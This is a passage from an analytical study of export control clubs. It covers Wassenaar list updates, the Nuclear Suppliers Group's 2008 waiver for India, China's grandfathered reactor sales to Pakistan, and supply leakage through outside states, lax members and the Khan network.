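Speed is the main argument for acting in smaller groups. Wassenaar normally changes its lists at one plenary a year, and the EU then takes most of another year to apply the result. The changes that Wassenaar's members agreed in December 2025 became EU law about eleven months later. The commitments that EU states accepted in April 2026 became law on the same day, after about seven months. Smaller groups save more time by not having to wait for Russia's agreement, which might never come. They can still be slow. The first uniform EU control on advanced chips came three years after the American one, and 22 months after the white paper proposed a way to adopt it.

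One argument for consensus is that a smaller group would leave out states such as Russia. As a member of Wassenaar, Russia has promised to control the listed items, must report its own export refusals, and is told of other members' refusals. A Russian exporter cannot easily claim not to know that another government turned down the same buyer. If the other members left, these promises would lapse.

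It is uncertain how much Russia's promises as a club member are worth. SIPRI found clear evidence that North Korea exported arms to Russia during 2025 in breach of a United Nations embargo. Russia had voted for that embargo, which is legally binding, so it would be surprising if it took a political promise more seriously when something important was at stake. The promises may matter more for ordinary sales to third countries, where Russia has less to gain from breaking them. Denial notices also have a drawback, since Russia learns from them which buyers worry its opponents.

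Wassenaar's control lists are a better argument for keeping it. György Molnár, the head of its secretariat, called them a "global standard" and a "public good" at a conference on the arms trade in August 2026 (Molnár 2026, *General Debate Statement*). He has an institutional interest in saying so, but governments do copy the lists, and the secretariat holds regular discussions with 45 countries outside the arrangement. SIPRI also found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing clubs, even though states were increasingly bypassing them.

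Consensus also protects members from their more powerful partners. The Dutch company ASML makes the world's leading machines for printing chips. According to the European Parliament briefing, it cooperated with American authorities over its most advanced machines in 2019 and again in January 2023. That October the United States extended its own controls to two older kinds of machine that only ASML made. In a formal club the Netherlands could have refused to make these controls a common rule, though it could not have prevented the United States from acting alone. In an informal group, the state with the most market power has more say over the terms. The white paper raised this concern, saying that individual EU countries faced pressure from abroad without a common European position.

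Making a control effective can also take a small group longer than agreeing on it. The sanctions on Russia are an extreme case. A large coalition backs them, yet Western components still reach Russian weapons through traders in China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere. One route named in the briefing runs through Türkiye, a Wassenaar member.

So far, the like-minded states' control lists have stayed fairly similar. Britain adopted its own 500-series entries in December 2025 (EMSNow, *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, 2025), and Norway incorporates the EU list into its regulations. South Korea added advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to its list in September 2026. Yulchon's *Korea’s Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) attributes these additions to the four clubs, but the EU put its advanced chip controls among the entries that no club had adopted,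 so Korea may well have followed its partners on those chips.

The gap between the formal and informal lists is nevertheless likely to grow each year the veto lasts. India and South Africa, for example, have no Wassenaar commitment to control the items in the EU's 500 series, and neither do states outside the club that model their lists on Wassenaar's. The states that did act also still differ slightly in what they control. In July 2026, eight months after the first common EU entries took effect, the Commission published a new compilation of additional national lists, with contributions from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

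## The 2008 waiver for India

On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, set aside one of its rules for India. Its members, then 45, agreed that they could sell India reactors and fuel, although India had nuclear weapons and kept part of its nuclear industry closed to inspectors.

The 2008 waiver was a country-specific exception. The members released sellers from the 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards when they dealt with India. The rule itself was a general criterion, meaning that it named no state and any state that met it qualified.

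Any state could formally qualify by opening all its nuclear material to inspection, but India could do so only by giving up its weapons. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1 January 1967, and India first did so in 1974. The 2008 waiver let India buy nuclear supplies while keeping its weapons. It set no conditions that other states could meet to qualify, so Pakistan could have made all the same promises as India without gaining the same right to buy.

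### From Washington to Vienna

The waiver grew out of a bargain between the United States and India. In the *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (White House, 18 July 2005), Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to work with allies "to adjust international regimes" so that India could take part in civil nuclear trade. Singh promised to separate India's civil nuclear plants from its military ones, and to place the civil plants under IAEA safeguards with an additional protocol. India would also continue existing policies, including its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, writes that Washington saw India's growing power as a counterweight to China.

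*U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr 2012), a report for the US Congress, describes the separation plan that the two governments agreed on in March 2006. India would put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards by 2014. Inspectors already had access to six of the 14, so the plan added eight. India kept the remaining eight power reactors out, along with its enrichment plants, most of its reprocessing plants and its fast breeder reactors, which can produce more bomb material than they consume. India decided which plants counted as civil, and it left some out only because they stood on sites of strategic importance. The uninspected power reactors could still supply the public electricity grid.

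American law was another obstacle, because the Atomic Energy Act requires full-scope safeguards for significant nuclear exports to states not recognised as nuclear powers. The Hyde Act of December 2006 let the president waive that requirement for India once he had certified seven steps, including a credible separation plan, the IAEA's approval of a safeguards agreement and a consensus decision by the NSG. Congress kept the rule that ends American nuclear trade if India tests again, and it prohibited most exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. In the bilateral agreement completed in July 2007, the United States consented in advance to India reprocessing American-supplied fuel, provided that India did so in a new, dedicated plant open to inspectors.

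The agreement with the IAEA took longer for domestic reasons. Singh's coalition depended on communist and other left-wing parties, which feared that the deal would draw India into a strategic alliance with the United States. In July 2008 he went ahead without them and survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink*. The IAEA's board approved the agreement on 1 August. It can cover as many facilities as India chooses to add, whereas earlier agreements with states outside the NPT typically covered one each.

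The preamble to India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA allows India to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stop. Indian officials suggested that inspections would last only as long as the supplies did. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, replied that the agreement's specific clauses on termination override the preamble. India and the agency never announced a common interpretation.

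### The two NSG meetings

India wanted a "clean" exemption, and on 6 August 2008 the United States gave the NSG a draft that set no conditions. Kerr notes that this draft was weaker than an American draft of 2006, which would have allowed a sale only if the selling government was satisfied that India was still keeping its commitments.

The members met in Vienna on 21 and 22 August and proposed more than 50 amendments. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the objections. They wanted members to stop nuclear trade with India if it conducted another nuclear test, and to rule out sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Some members also wanted to require an additional protocol, or to review India's conduct periodically. Canada and Japan reportedly supported some of the amendments. Pranab Mukherjee, India's external affairs minister, said India could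 not accept "prescriptive conditionalities".

When the group met again on 4 September, members argued mainly about nuclear testing. On the second day the talks ran until 2.30 in the morning, according to Pacific Forum (2019), and members still disagreed about whether the text should say that a test would automatically end all cooperation. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, made at least two dozen calls in two days, according to the press report *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India*. Eventually only Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were still openly objecting.

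China's part is less clear. The Southeast Missourian's *US India nuclear agreement approved by 45 nation group* counts it among more than a dozen states that at first tried to block approval. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar relying on reports, wrote that month that Beijing had apparently worked against the waiver behind the scenes and given way only after Bush appealed to President Hu Jintao (Lewis 2008).

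The holdouts gave way after Mukherjee issued a statement on 5 September. *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee 2008) reaffirmed India's test moratorium and its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Mukherjee said India would not be a source of enrichment or reprocessing technology, would sign an additional protocol for its civil plants, and would follow NSG and MTCR guidelines. Several governments said the statement had been decisive for them, although Kerr finds no new commitment in it. On 4 September, a spokesman for India's ruling party had said the country was ready to test "not once, not twice but a hundred times" if its interests required it.

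The statement probably helped because it gave the holdouts something to refer to. The members wrote in the waiver that they had based it on the commitments India reiterated on 5 September. New Zealand then declared that an Indian test would make the exemption "null and void", and Ireland and Japan made similar statements. These were national interpretations, and India had not agreed to them. The table compares the main demands with the final text, which the IAEA circulated as *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008).

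| What some members wanted | What the members adopted |
|---|---|
| End trade if India tests | A meeting if any member thinks circumstances require one |
| Ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology | The existing guidelines, which urge restraint |
| Require an additional protocol | A note that India has committed itself to signing one |
| Review India's conduct periodically | Regular consultation, and reports at each plenary on approved sales |

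Under the waiver, sellers may supply trigger list and dual-use items only for peaceful use in Indian civil facilities under IAEA safeguards, and all the other guidelines still apply.

The Carnegie Endowment (2008), an American research institute, complained that the waiver included none of the Hyde Act's conditions. Kerr considers the Indian commitments listed in the waiver essentially the same as the act's requirements. The two judgements are compatible, because the members cited the commitments as their reasons for granting the waiver but did not make it lapse if India broke them.

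Once the objectors had agreed to the exemption, the consensus rule protected India. They could withdraw the exemption only if every other member consented, including the United States, France and Russia, which all hoped to sell to India. Each objector could still refuse its own exports.

They later won one of their demands, a ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales to India, through a rule that applies to all buyers. According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, American diplomats had persuaded them to drop the ban from the waiver partly because the group was already negotiating stricter conditions for all buyers. The conditions adopted in 2011 require the buyer to be an NPT party, which excludes India without naming it.

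The US House of Representatives approved the bilateral agreement by 298 votes to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13. It entered into force on 6 December 2008.

### The arguments for the exception

Supporters relied on India's export record, which Mukherjee called "impeccable". The comparison with Pakistan helped his case, because it had emerged in 2004 that Abdul Qadeer Khan, Pakistan's leading nuclear procurement agent, had passed enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

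India's record as a buyer was much worse. It had made its 1974 device with a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes. Hibbs describes India and Pakistan both trying for decades to defeat the NSG's controls. The waiver's supporters therefore had a stronger case that India would not sell to others than that it would not misuse what it bought. The deal did change India's attitude to the NSG, which it had long called an unjust cartel. Two days after the waiver, India told the IAEA that it would adhere to the group's guidelines.

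Another argument was that the deal would bring more reactors under inspection. The safeguards agreement entered into force in May 2009, and that October India submitted a list of 14 facilities. The list did not yet include six reactors in the separation plan, which India still intended to add by 2014. Kerr reports that India's additional protocol leaves out most of the standard provisions and requires India only to give the IAEA information about its nuclear exports.

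The value of the extra inspections is also debatable. They give suppliers some assurance that India uses imported fuel and reactors for electricity, but they do not limit its weapons programme, because India chose which plants to open to inspectors and kept enough closed to go on making bomb material.

The waiver's supporters could also argue that India already had the bomb, so by 2008 refusing to sell it nuclear technology could no longer keep it from becoming a nuclear power, and the refusal kept suppliers out of a large market. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who saw denial only as a way to stop a first bomb. But denial could still affect how many weapons India built, and the critics' most technical objection concerned this effect.

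The promised market for reactors was slow to appear. India said it intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of American reactors and set aside sites for them, and the French company AREVA offered to build up to six reactors. A decade before Hibbs wrote, the plans included 12 new plants with American and French companies, but none had materialised by November 2024. Officials from the supplier countries told him that the main obstacle was India's 2010 liability act, which makes suppliers as well as operators liable for damage from a reactor accident.

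According to the EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle*, Russia gained the most from the waiver because it was willing to cover the liability risk with expensive insurance. Before the waiver, Russia had also negotiated an agreement to build four more reactors in India if the NSG allowed it. American lawmakers worried in 2008 that foreign rivals would get a head start while Congress deliberated, but a liability law India passed in 2010 did more to hold back American companies than the delay did.

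### The arguments against it

Critics saw the waiver as a reward for staying outside the NPT. It let India buy civil nuclear technology, as states that had renounced nuclear weapons under the treaty could, while keeping its nuclear weapons. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called the deal a "non-proliferation disaster" (Lobe, 2008, *INDIA/US*). Democratic members of Congress Edward Markey and Ellen Tauscher warned that the NSG would "vote itself out of existence" if it approved the waiver without conditions.

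The prediction about the group was wrong, at least if taken literally. The NSG still exists and has since tightened its rules on enrichment. The effect on the treaty is harder to measure. Hibbs lists Iran, North Korea, the established nuclear powers and rising expectations of nuclear technology as strains on the NPT in 2024. He does not list the waiver, but he does count exceptions made by powerful suppliers among the NSG's current difficulties. The NPT members seem to have cared less about the principle than their declarations suggest. Their 2010 review conference urged suppliers to respect the treaty's safeguards article, but several members continued to sign nuclear agreements with India.

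The objection about uranium concerns a kind of substitution that inspectors cannot detect. Suppose that a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its power stations need all of it. If it starts importing 300 tonnes for the power stations, it can send 300 tonnes of its own to the reactors that make plutonium for weapons. Inspectors could confirm that every gram of the imported uranium had gone into electricity, and the imports would still have made more bombs possible. (These figures are invented.)

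Fuel was the fastest-growing part of the trade. AREVA had delivered 300 tonnes of uranium by March 2012, Kazakhstan was supplying India under a six-year arrangement, and Russia had signed a fuel contract in 2009. India could therefore use imported fuel in its power reactors and save its own uranium for weapons, as critics had feared. Whether it did so is uncertain, because the plants that would provide the evidence are closed to international inspectors. Denying India fuel would not necessarily have limited its arsenal, since a government that cared enough about weapons could have let its power stations run short.

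The critics also expected other states to demand the same treatment. Pakistan objected early, complaining to ElBaradei in July 2008 that the IAEA's board was being asked to approve India's safeguards agreement without knowing which facilities it covered. The NSG has not given Pakistan or anyone else a comparable waiver. China kept selling Pakistan reactors, but justified the sales by claiming that the two countries had agreed on them before the 1992 rule. The critics were again partly right, since equal treatment has dominated the dispute over who may join the group.

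### India and Pakistan apply to join

The waiver let India buy from NSG members without joining the group. In November 2010 the United States announced support for India's full membership in all four supplier clubs, and by 2018 India had joined all of them except the NSG. None of the three it joined requires members to be party to the NPT. China belonged to none of the three, so it could not vote against India.

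The NSG's membership rules are ambiguous about whether a state outside the NPT can join. In 2001 members agreed on five factors to consider when a state applies, including full compliance with the NPT or an equivalent agreement, but a state that falls short on one is not automatically ineligible. India's supporters add that France took part in the original group before it had joined the NPT. The precedent is imperfect, because France had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 and so could later join the NPT and keep its weapons.

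India applied to join the NSG in May 2016, and Pakistan applied soon afterwards. Participants cited by Hibbs said China encouraged Pakistan to apply in step with India. The NSG met in Seoul that June and decided only to continue discussing states outside the NPT. World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* reported India's account that most speakers had supported it and "one country" had persistently raised procedural hurdles. A Chinese spokeswoman answered that China's position applied to all states outside the NPT and targeted no one. Ayres, in *Joining the Club*, counted more than forty members in favour of India, though eighteen non-proliferation experts had opposed making another exception for India.

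Hibbs doubts that China was the only obstacle. He reports that a significant number of members in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific do not want to admit either country now, including some that officially support India in principle. Under a consensus rule, governments with private doubts can let China take the blame. Some of their doubts come from India's conduct in the clubs it has already joined. One official told Hibbs that India "has been difficult" there, without giving details. Soon after joining the MTCR, India also agreed to produce an advanced long-range cruise missile with Russia, which annoyed Western members that had supported its entry.

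India and Pakistan have both applied to join the group. India wants to be judged on its own qualifications, as it was in 2008, while Pakistan and China want criteria that would apply to every applicant outside the NPT. China has made clear that it will not accept India unless the same decision also gives Pakistan a way to join.

Membership criteria may not be neutral, because the people who write them know which applicants will meet them. If applicants had to show that their nuclear technology had never leaked to other states, the Khan affair would count against Pakistan. If they had to be NPT parties, both India and Pakistan would fail. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who chaired the NSG and now heads the IAEA, worked with American officials on criteria that would admit India and could apply to later candidates, including Pakistan. One member objected on procedural grounds, and others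 suspected that the criteria favoured India.

If only India or only Pakistan were admitted, the new member could veto its rival's application. The existing members could make it promise not to vote on that application. Hibbs objects that this would weaken the consensus rule on a very important decision.

The group has made no membership decisions since 2018, and Jordan and Namibia have also applied. India's application was still pending in early 2026, and the group seems not to have decided on it since. In late 2025 India's parliament passed a nuclear law, known as SHANTI, that defines the responsibilities of operators and suppliers more clearly. The EurAsian Times suggests the law may help India's bid by making the country look friendlier to foreign nuclear companies. The law would not remove China's objection, and India's case for entry is still the one its supporters made in 2008. Parekh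 (2026), in *India's Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*, argues that the group should judge candidates on their proliferation record and drop the NPT as a factor.

Membership would change little about India's nuclear trade, because the waiver already permits it. The NSG's chair consults India about changes to the guidelines, but India has no vote on them. As a member, India could block changes it disliked, including any attempt to withdraw its exemption.

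## China's reactor sales to Pakistan and the dispute over prior contracts

At the United States' request, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception that lets India buy foreign reactors and fuel. China has sold power reactors to Pakistan without such an exception, although it joined the group in 2004 and Pakistan keeps its weapons programme closed to inspectors. China argues that these sales are grandfathered, meaning exempt from the group's rule because the two countries agreed on them before China joined.

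New supply rules often exempt existing contracts, since governments would otherwise have to break them or leave plants half built. When NSG members made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply in April 1992, they exempted "existing agreements and contracts", according to the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992). But they also stressed that it was important for all supplies to conform to the new policy.

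The members did not specify how much an old agreement covers. A contract names a particular plant, price and delivery date, but a framework agreement may commit two governments only to cooperate on nuclear power. If the exemption covers everything later built under the framework, the seller can keep adding reactors for decades, but if it covers only signed contracts, it ends once those plants are finished. The members exempted "agreements" as well as contracts, which gives the broader reading some support, though their appeal for conformity suggests that they expected the exempt trade to shrink.

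### Chashma 1 and 2, and China's declaration of 2004

China contracted in 1991 to build a 325 MW reactor at Chashma, in Pakistan's Punjab province. It did not belong to the NSG, so it needed no exemption. Wolf (2004), a US assistant secretary of state, recalled in his testimony to Congress, *China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*, that Washington had asked China in 1995 to join either the NSG or the Zangger Committee. China chose the committee, which it joined in 1997, because it was supplying Chashma. Under the committee's rules, as the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) explains, a buyer outside the NPT must accept inspection of the imported item and the nuclear material used with it, but not of its other plants. Chashma 1 met that condition.

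In 2002, and again in late 2003, Chinese officials asked NSG members how the group treated existing contracts. China applied to join in January 2004. On 5 May, while its application was pending, it signed the contract for Chashma 2, a similar reactor, according to Kan's *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan*, an edited version of a report for the US Congress. At a US House of Representatives hearing that month, one speaker objected that China meant to supply Pakistan with another power plant even as it applied. Wolf replied that the United States would have preferred no such deal, but that Chashma 2 would be under IAEA safeguards and the rules had always let new members complete agreements and contracts made before they joined. The group admitted China at the end of May.

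When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it told the other members what it still intended to supply to Pakistan. Vishwanathan's *‘Chinese Checkers’ At The Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists fuel and lifetime support for Chashma 1 and 2, heavy water and safety services for an older power plant at Karachi, and fuel and safety services for two research reactors. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs, 2011) reports, citing people who were present, that China also said it had no intention of selling power reactors beyond Chashma 2. These accounts come from participants and analysts because the group keeps its exchanges confidential. Condoleezza Rice publicly repeated their substance in April 2006.

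After joining, China amended its export regulations to require full-scope safeguards, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its case for selling reactors to Pakistan therefore depends on the exemption for prior contracts.

### Chashma 3 and 4

In October 2008, a month after the waiver for India, China agreed to build two more reactors at Chashma. Each was to produce 340 MW, according to the Indian newspaper The Hindu. The two governments settled the financing in February 2010. China's share was 80%, according to the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington research institute. Chinese companies signed the construction contract in June.

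That month the NSG was about to meet in Christchurch, New Zealand. *China, Pakistan, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2010) listed three options for China. It could ask for an exemption, as the United States had done for India. It could also claim that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered the reactors, or ignore the guidelines, which are not binding. At the meeting, several members asked for clarification, and Chinese officials replied vaguely that their exports would follow the guidelines. In September the foreign ministry said that the reactors were "based on" an agreement signed with Pakistan in 2003.

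Other accounts of China's case name different agreements.

| Agreement invoked | Reported by | Before the 1992 rule? | Before China joined in 2004? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship* | Yes | Yes |
| 1991 | Vishwanathan | Yes | Yes |
| 2003 | Kan | No | Yes |

If the clause protects whatever a new member agreed before joining, as Wolf understood it, any of the three is old enough to qualify. But China's 2004 declaration named particular plants, which a government that believed a framework agreement covered any number of reactors had no need to do. China could answer that it was describing its plans at the time, not making a promise, but the other members had that statement before them when they admitted China.

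The United States said the sale needed an exemption, and in June 2010 the State Department called on China to request one. In July, Vann Van Diepen, then acting head of the department's non-proliferation bureau, told a House subcommittee that the administration had decided to vote against the exemption. China therefore had little reason to request it.

Some other members did not want a formal request either. They feared a long argument over diluting the guidelines, Chinese pressure on individual governments, and a Chinese threat to leave the group if the request failed. Some thought accepting the grandfathering claim would do the least damage, though Hibbs doubted it would be credible.

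When the NSG met again in June 2011, at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, the United States and European governments expressed concern and asked for more information. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a diplomat who attended told reporters that the Chinese delegation had said the reactors came under the agreement grandfathered in 2004 and felt no need to go further. In mid-2011 China also told the group that it had informed the IAEA of its planned reactor exports in 2004, in a declaration under its additional protocol. Such declarations are confidential, so the other members could not check this. Even if it was true, China had apparently not given the NSG the same information.

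In 2006, according to Vishwanathan, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, including China, agreed by consensus that a government invoking the grandfather clause must produce documents such as commercial contracts. China signed its contract for Chashma 3 and 4 six years after joining the group. The 2006 standard would have excluded the two reactors if only a contract counted, but a government could argue that a framework agreement is also a document. The members discussed the matter again in Seattle in June 2012 and reached no consensus.

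### Karachi and Chashma 5

Vishwanathan warned in 2012 that China seemed to be planning two more reactors at Karachi and would probably claim that the 1991 agreement covered them too. China later supplied two reactors there, much larger than those at Chashma. Hibbs reported that by November 2024 China was justifying all its reactor exports to Pakistan by saying that the supply agreements predated 1992. This claim is harder to reconcile with the facts than the earlier one, because the Chashma 2 contract dates from 2004 and the foreign ministry had itself based Chashma 3 and 4 on a 2003 agreement.

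American officials continued to object. When another agreement for two reactors became public, a State Department official told the Washington Free Beacon (*China’s Nuke Sales a Go*) that the agreement "extends beyond cooperation that was 'grandfathered'" in 2004, and urged China to be more transparent.

China indicated as early as November 2010 that it planned a fifth reactor at Chashma. The Washington Free Beacon's *Concerns Proliferating* cited unnamed American officials who said Chinese negotiators had urged Pakistan to keep secret a further sale for the site. A Chinese spokesman denied that the sale violated the NSG's guidelines. The United States raised the Chashma sales at several NSG meetings without getting a decision.

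### Russia's sales to India

Russia had used similar arguments for its sales to India, which was under the same restriction as Pakistan until 2008. For the reactors Russia built at Kudankulam, in southern India, it relied on an agreement the Soviet Union made with India before the 1992 rule. Russia's claim was simpler than China's because Russia had been a member of the group throughout, so the date that mattered was 1992.

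Russia used a separate exception to supply uranium fuel to the power station at Tarapur, in western India. The 1992 statement lets suppliers help a plant without full-scope safeguards in exceptional cases, when the goods are "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities" and inspectors have access to the plant. Russia said that refusing the fuel would create a safety risk, and it went ahead although many members objected. Its argument stretched the exception, since an operator that runs short of fuel can usually shut a reactor down safely. If lack of fuel counted as a danger, the exception would cover supplies to almost any working reactor.

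Wolf told Congress in 2004 that Russia had been difficult on certain NSG issues, probably to protect its nuclear trade with India, and predicted that China would not be. He was wrong about China, and Russia was more careful than China about seeking permission. Russia's agreement to build four more reactors in India, negotiated before the waiver, depended on the NSG's permission, while China sought none for additional reactors in Pakistan. After the waiver, Russia did not have to defend new sales to India within the NSG.

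### Whether the exception for India made the difference

Many critics thought the 2008 waiver had opened the way for China's later sales. Hibbs wrote in 2010 that the United States found it harder to complain about reactors for Pakistan after pressing the NSG and China to exempt India. A year later he wrote that China and Pakistan saw the American deal as a "game changer". A commentary in the Indian newspaper DNA said China had dropped its opposition to the waiver while hinting that Pakistan should get one too. The timing fits this view, because China said in 2004 that it would stop at Chashma 2 but agreed to sell more reactors a month after the waiver.

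But governments rarely negotiate a deal for two reactors in a month, so talks had probably begun earlier. Those talks could still have been a response to the American plan for India, which had been public since July 2005.

There is also good evidence that China would have sold Pakistan the reactors without the waiver. It stayed out of the NSG in the 1990s to protect its trade with Pakistan, asked about grandfathering before it applied, and signed the Chashma 2 contract just before it joined. According to NTI, analysts generally trace China's help for Pakistan to a wish to contain India, which did not depend on the waiver. Cheap credit seems to have mattered more to Pakistan than the NSG's approval, since Pakistani officials said the deal would have been impossible without China's generous terms.

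Russia supplied the Tarapur fuel before any exception for India existed, when other members could object without embarrassment, and their objections did not stop it. The later waiver for India therefore probably weakened the protests against China without deciding whether the sales went ahead. It may also have affected China's choice of argument. Without it, China might have sold fewer reactors or waited longer, but that is hard to establish from public evidence.

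### Why the group never ruled

The NSG could approve the sales only by consensus, and the United States had said it would vote no. A decision that the sales broke the guidelines would also have needed consensus, and China, as a member, could block it. The group adopted neither decision, which in practice let China proceed. The Vivekananda International Foundation, an Indian think tank, wrote that the group had "buckled" and legitimised the supply of two reactors, although it had not approved the sales.

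The NSG has no court or arbitrator to settle what its guidelines mean, as states can agree to have under a treaty. The guidelines provide for consultations, which the members held, but each government otherwise interprets the exemption for prior contracts itself, so China applied its own reading to its exports. No court or club could rule on the reactor sales, but US law did reach some of the supplies. In December 2010 a Shanghai paint company owned by the American firm PPG pleaded guilty in a US court to illegally sending American coatings through China to the Chashma 2 reactor.

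Members also had commercial leverage over China, which, as Hibbs pointed out in 2010, needed uranium from Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan and support from foreign reactor companies. Using that leverage would have cost those countries business and might have driven a fast-growing exporter out of the group. *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2011) reports that at a Brussels workshop in May 2011, attended by officials from 30 member governments, some participants doubted that stopping a small amount of trade was worth the negotiations needed even to agree on criteria for an exception for Pakistan. That view was defensible for two modest reactors under IAEA safeguards, but less so after China used the same argument to justify the larger Karachi plants.

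Hibbs and two Carnegie colleagues, Toby Dalton and George Perkovich, proposed in June 2011 that the group write criteria under which states without full-scope safeguards could qualify for civil nuclear trade. China and Pakistan could then have made their trade legitimate by meeting those criteria. Opponents could reply that NPT members had agreed at their 2010 review conference that buyers should accept full-scope safeguards. Those safeguards were still a condition of supply in 2026.

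The other members had the most influence over China's terms before they admitted it, when any of them could have blocked its entry. A club should therefore settle a candidate's existing deals before admitting it, listing each plant and contract by name. In 2004 the NSG's guidelines did not yet require candidates to give these details, and Wolf presented China's offer to provide them as a sign of good faith. China's list seems to have been quite specific, so a list is not enough. The members would also have had to make it a written condition of entry and state that nothing else was exempt. China could still have broken that condition, but it could hardly have claimed that the new reactors were part of the old deal.

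## Suppliers outside the clubs

Leakage is supply that reaches a buyer despite a club's refusal to sell. It can come from a government outside the club, which is not bound by the club's rules. It can also come from a member government that ignores the rules or applies them loosely, or from private firms in member states that evade their government's controls or exploit gaps in them.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Club members can bargain with an outside government or punish it, and they can pressure a lax member, but only police, customs officers and intelligence services can catch a firm that lies about its customer.

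### Chinese and North Korean missiles

China had not joined the MTCR when it agreed to sell Pakistan the M-11, a ballistic missile with an advertised range of about 300 km and a payload of 800 kg. Chinese officials said the missile fell outside the regime's limits. The United States disagreed because the M-11 would fly farther with a 500 kg payload.

The United States could not accuse China of breaking a club commitment, so it used a 1990 law that penalises foreign companies for trading in missile items. It sanctioned two Chinese companies in June 1991 and lifted the sanctions in March 1992, after China promised to observe the MTCR guidelines. It imposed new sanctions in August 1993 over M-11 technology. These ended after a joint statement of October 1994, which settled the argument about payload: China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles inherently capable of carrying 500 kg for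 300 km.

China's promises became more specific, but they did not keep the M-11 out of Pakistan. In September 1999, American intelligence agencies published their assessment that Pakistan had the missiles. The United States never imposed the heavier penalties that its law prescribed for selling complete missiles. Those penalties would have done more damage to trade with China. In November 2000, China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and in August 2002 it published its own missile control list.

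China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the partners did not admit it because the United States doubted that Chinese companies had stopped selling missile technology. The partners lost a chance to hold a major supplier to their rules, though China's reactor sales to Pakistan after it joined the NSG suggest that MTCR membership might not have constrained it much. Joining would be harder for China now, because India has become a partner and could block its admission, as China blocks India's in the NSG.

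North Korea had much less trade to lose. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) links it to the missile programmes of Iran, Libya and Pakistan. According to officials cited in the paper, North Korea's dealings with Pakistan began as early as 1993 with plans for the Nodong missile. Pakistan tested its own version, the Ghauri-1, in April 1998. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying 15 North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, and the United States let it continue because no law prohibited the sale.

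### A lenient member

In a well-documented case, one member, France, applied the rules loosely when it sold laboratory equipment to Romania. Romania wanted hot cells, shielded chambers where technicians can extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, reconstructs the purchase from Romanian and American records and from interviews.

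Romania negotiated with the American company General Atomics while also approaching Britain, France, Sweden and West Germany. After President Carter took office, Romanian officials expected stricter American terms. In 1978, the year NSG members published their guidelines, Romania bought the cells from a French company, Ateliers et Chantiers de Bretagne, which offered a much better price and less intrusive inspections. In 1983 Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian leader, ordered scientists to use the cells to extract plutonium, and they succeeded two years later.

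It is hard to call this cheating, because the guidelines urged restraint in selling the most sensitive plants but let each government decide what restraint meant, and Romania was still far from building a bomb. Russia used similar latitude to sell fuel to Tarapur.

Members can also undercut one another without meaning to. Brockmann cites a 2002 report by the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that many NSG members did not share even basic information and some reported their refusals late or not at all. The no-undercut rule cannot work in those cases, because a government has no reason to consult a partner about a refusal it has not heard of. Secure electronic systems have since solved part of the problem.

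### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan's network relied on private firms. In the 1970s Khan worked at a Dutch enrichment plant owned by Urenco, a European company that makes centrifuges. In 1975 he took design information and lists of component suppliers to Pakistan. His laboratory there built two models of centrifuge, the P-1 and the P-2, and the P-2 had about twice the capacity of the P-1.

The network also included several European engineers whom Khan knew from companies that had supplied Urenco. Some had since founded their own consultancies. The network reportedly offered Iraq a bomb design in 1990. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, admitted selling Iran two containers of surplus Pakistani centrifuge equipment in 1994 and 1995 for $3 million.

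Libya was the largest customer, and Braun and Chyba put its payments at about $100 million. The network offered it an almost complete enrichment plant and divided the work among several countries:

- Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company, made centrifuge components.
- EKA, a Turkish electrical company, reportedly bought the motors and frequency converters. The converters are the kind of inverter that Pakistan had been seeking in the 1970s.
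- Tahir arranged for the goods to pass through Dubai, which hid their destination.

This arrangement made the trade hard to detect. A factory in Malaysia could make precision parts for a client in Dubai without its own government seeing anything nuclear in the order. Braun and Chyba point out that nothing prevented a European engineer from advising such companies if the end use was disguised well enough. They ask how the authorities let the consultants carry on for so many years, but do not answer. One reason is probably that governments often did not share their intelligence.

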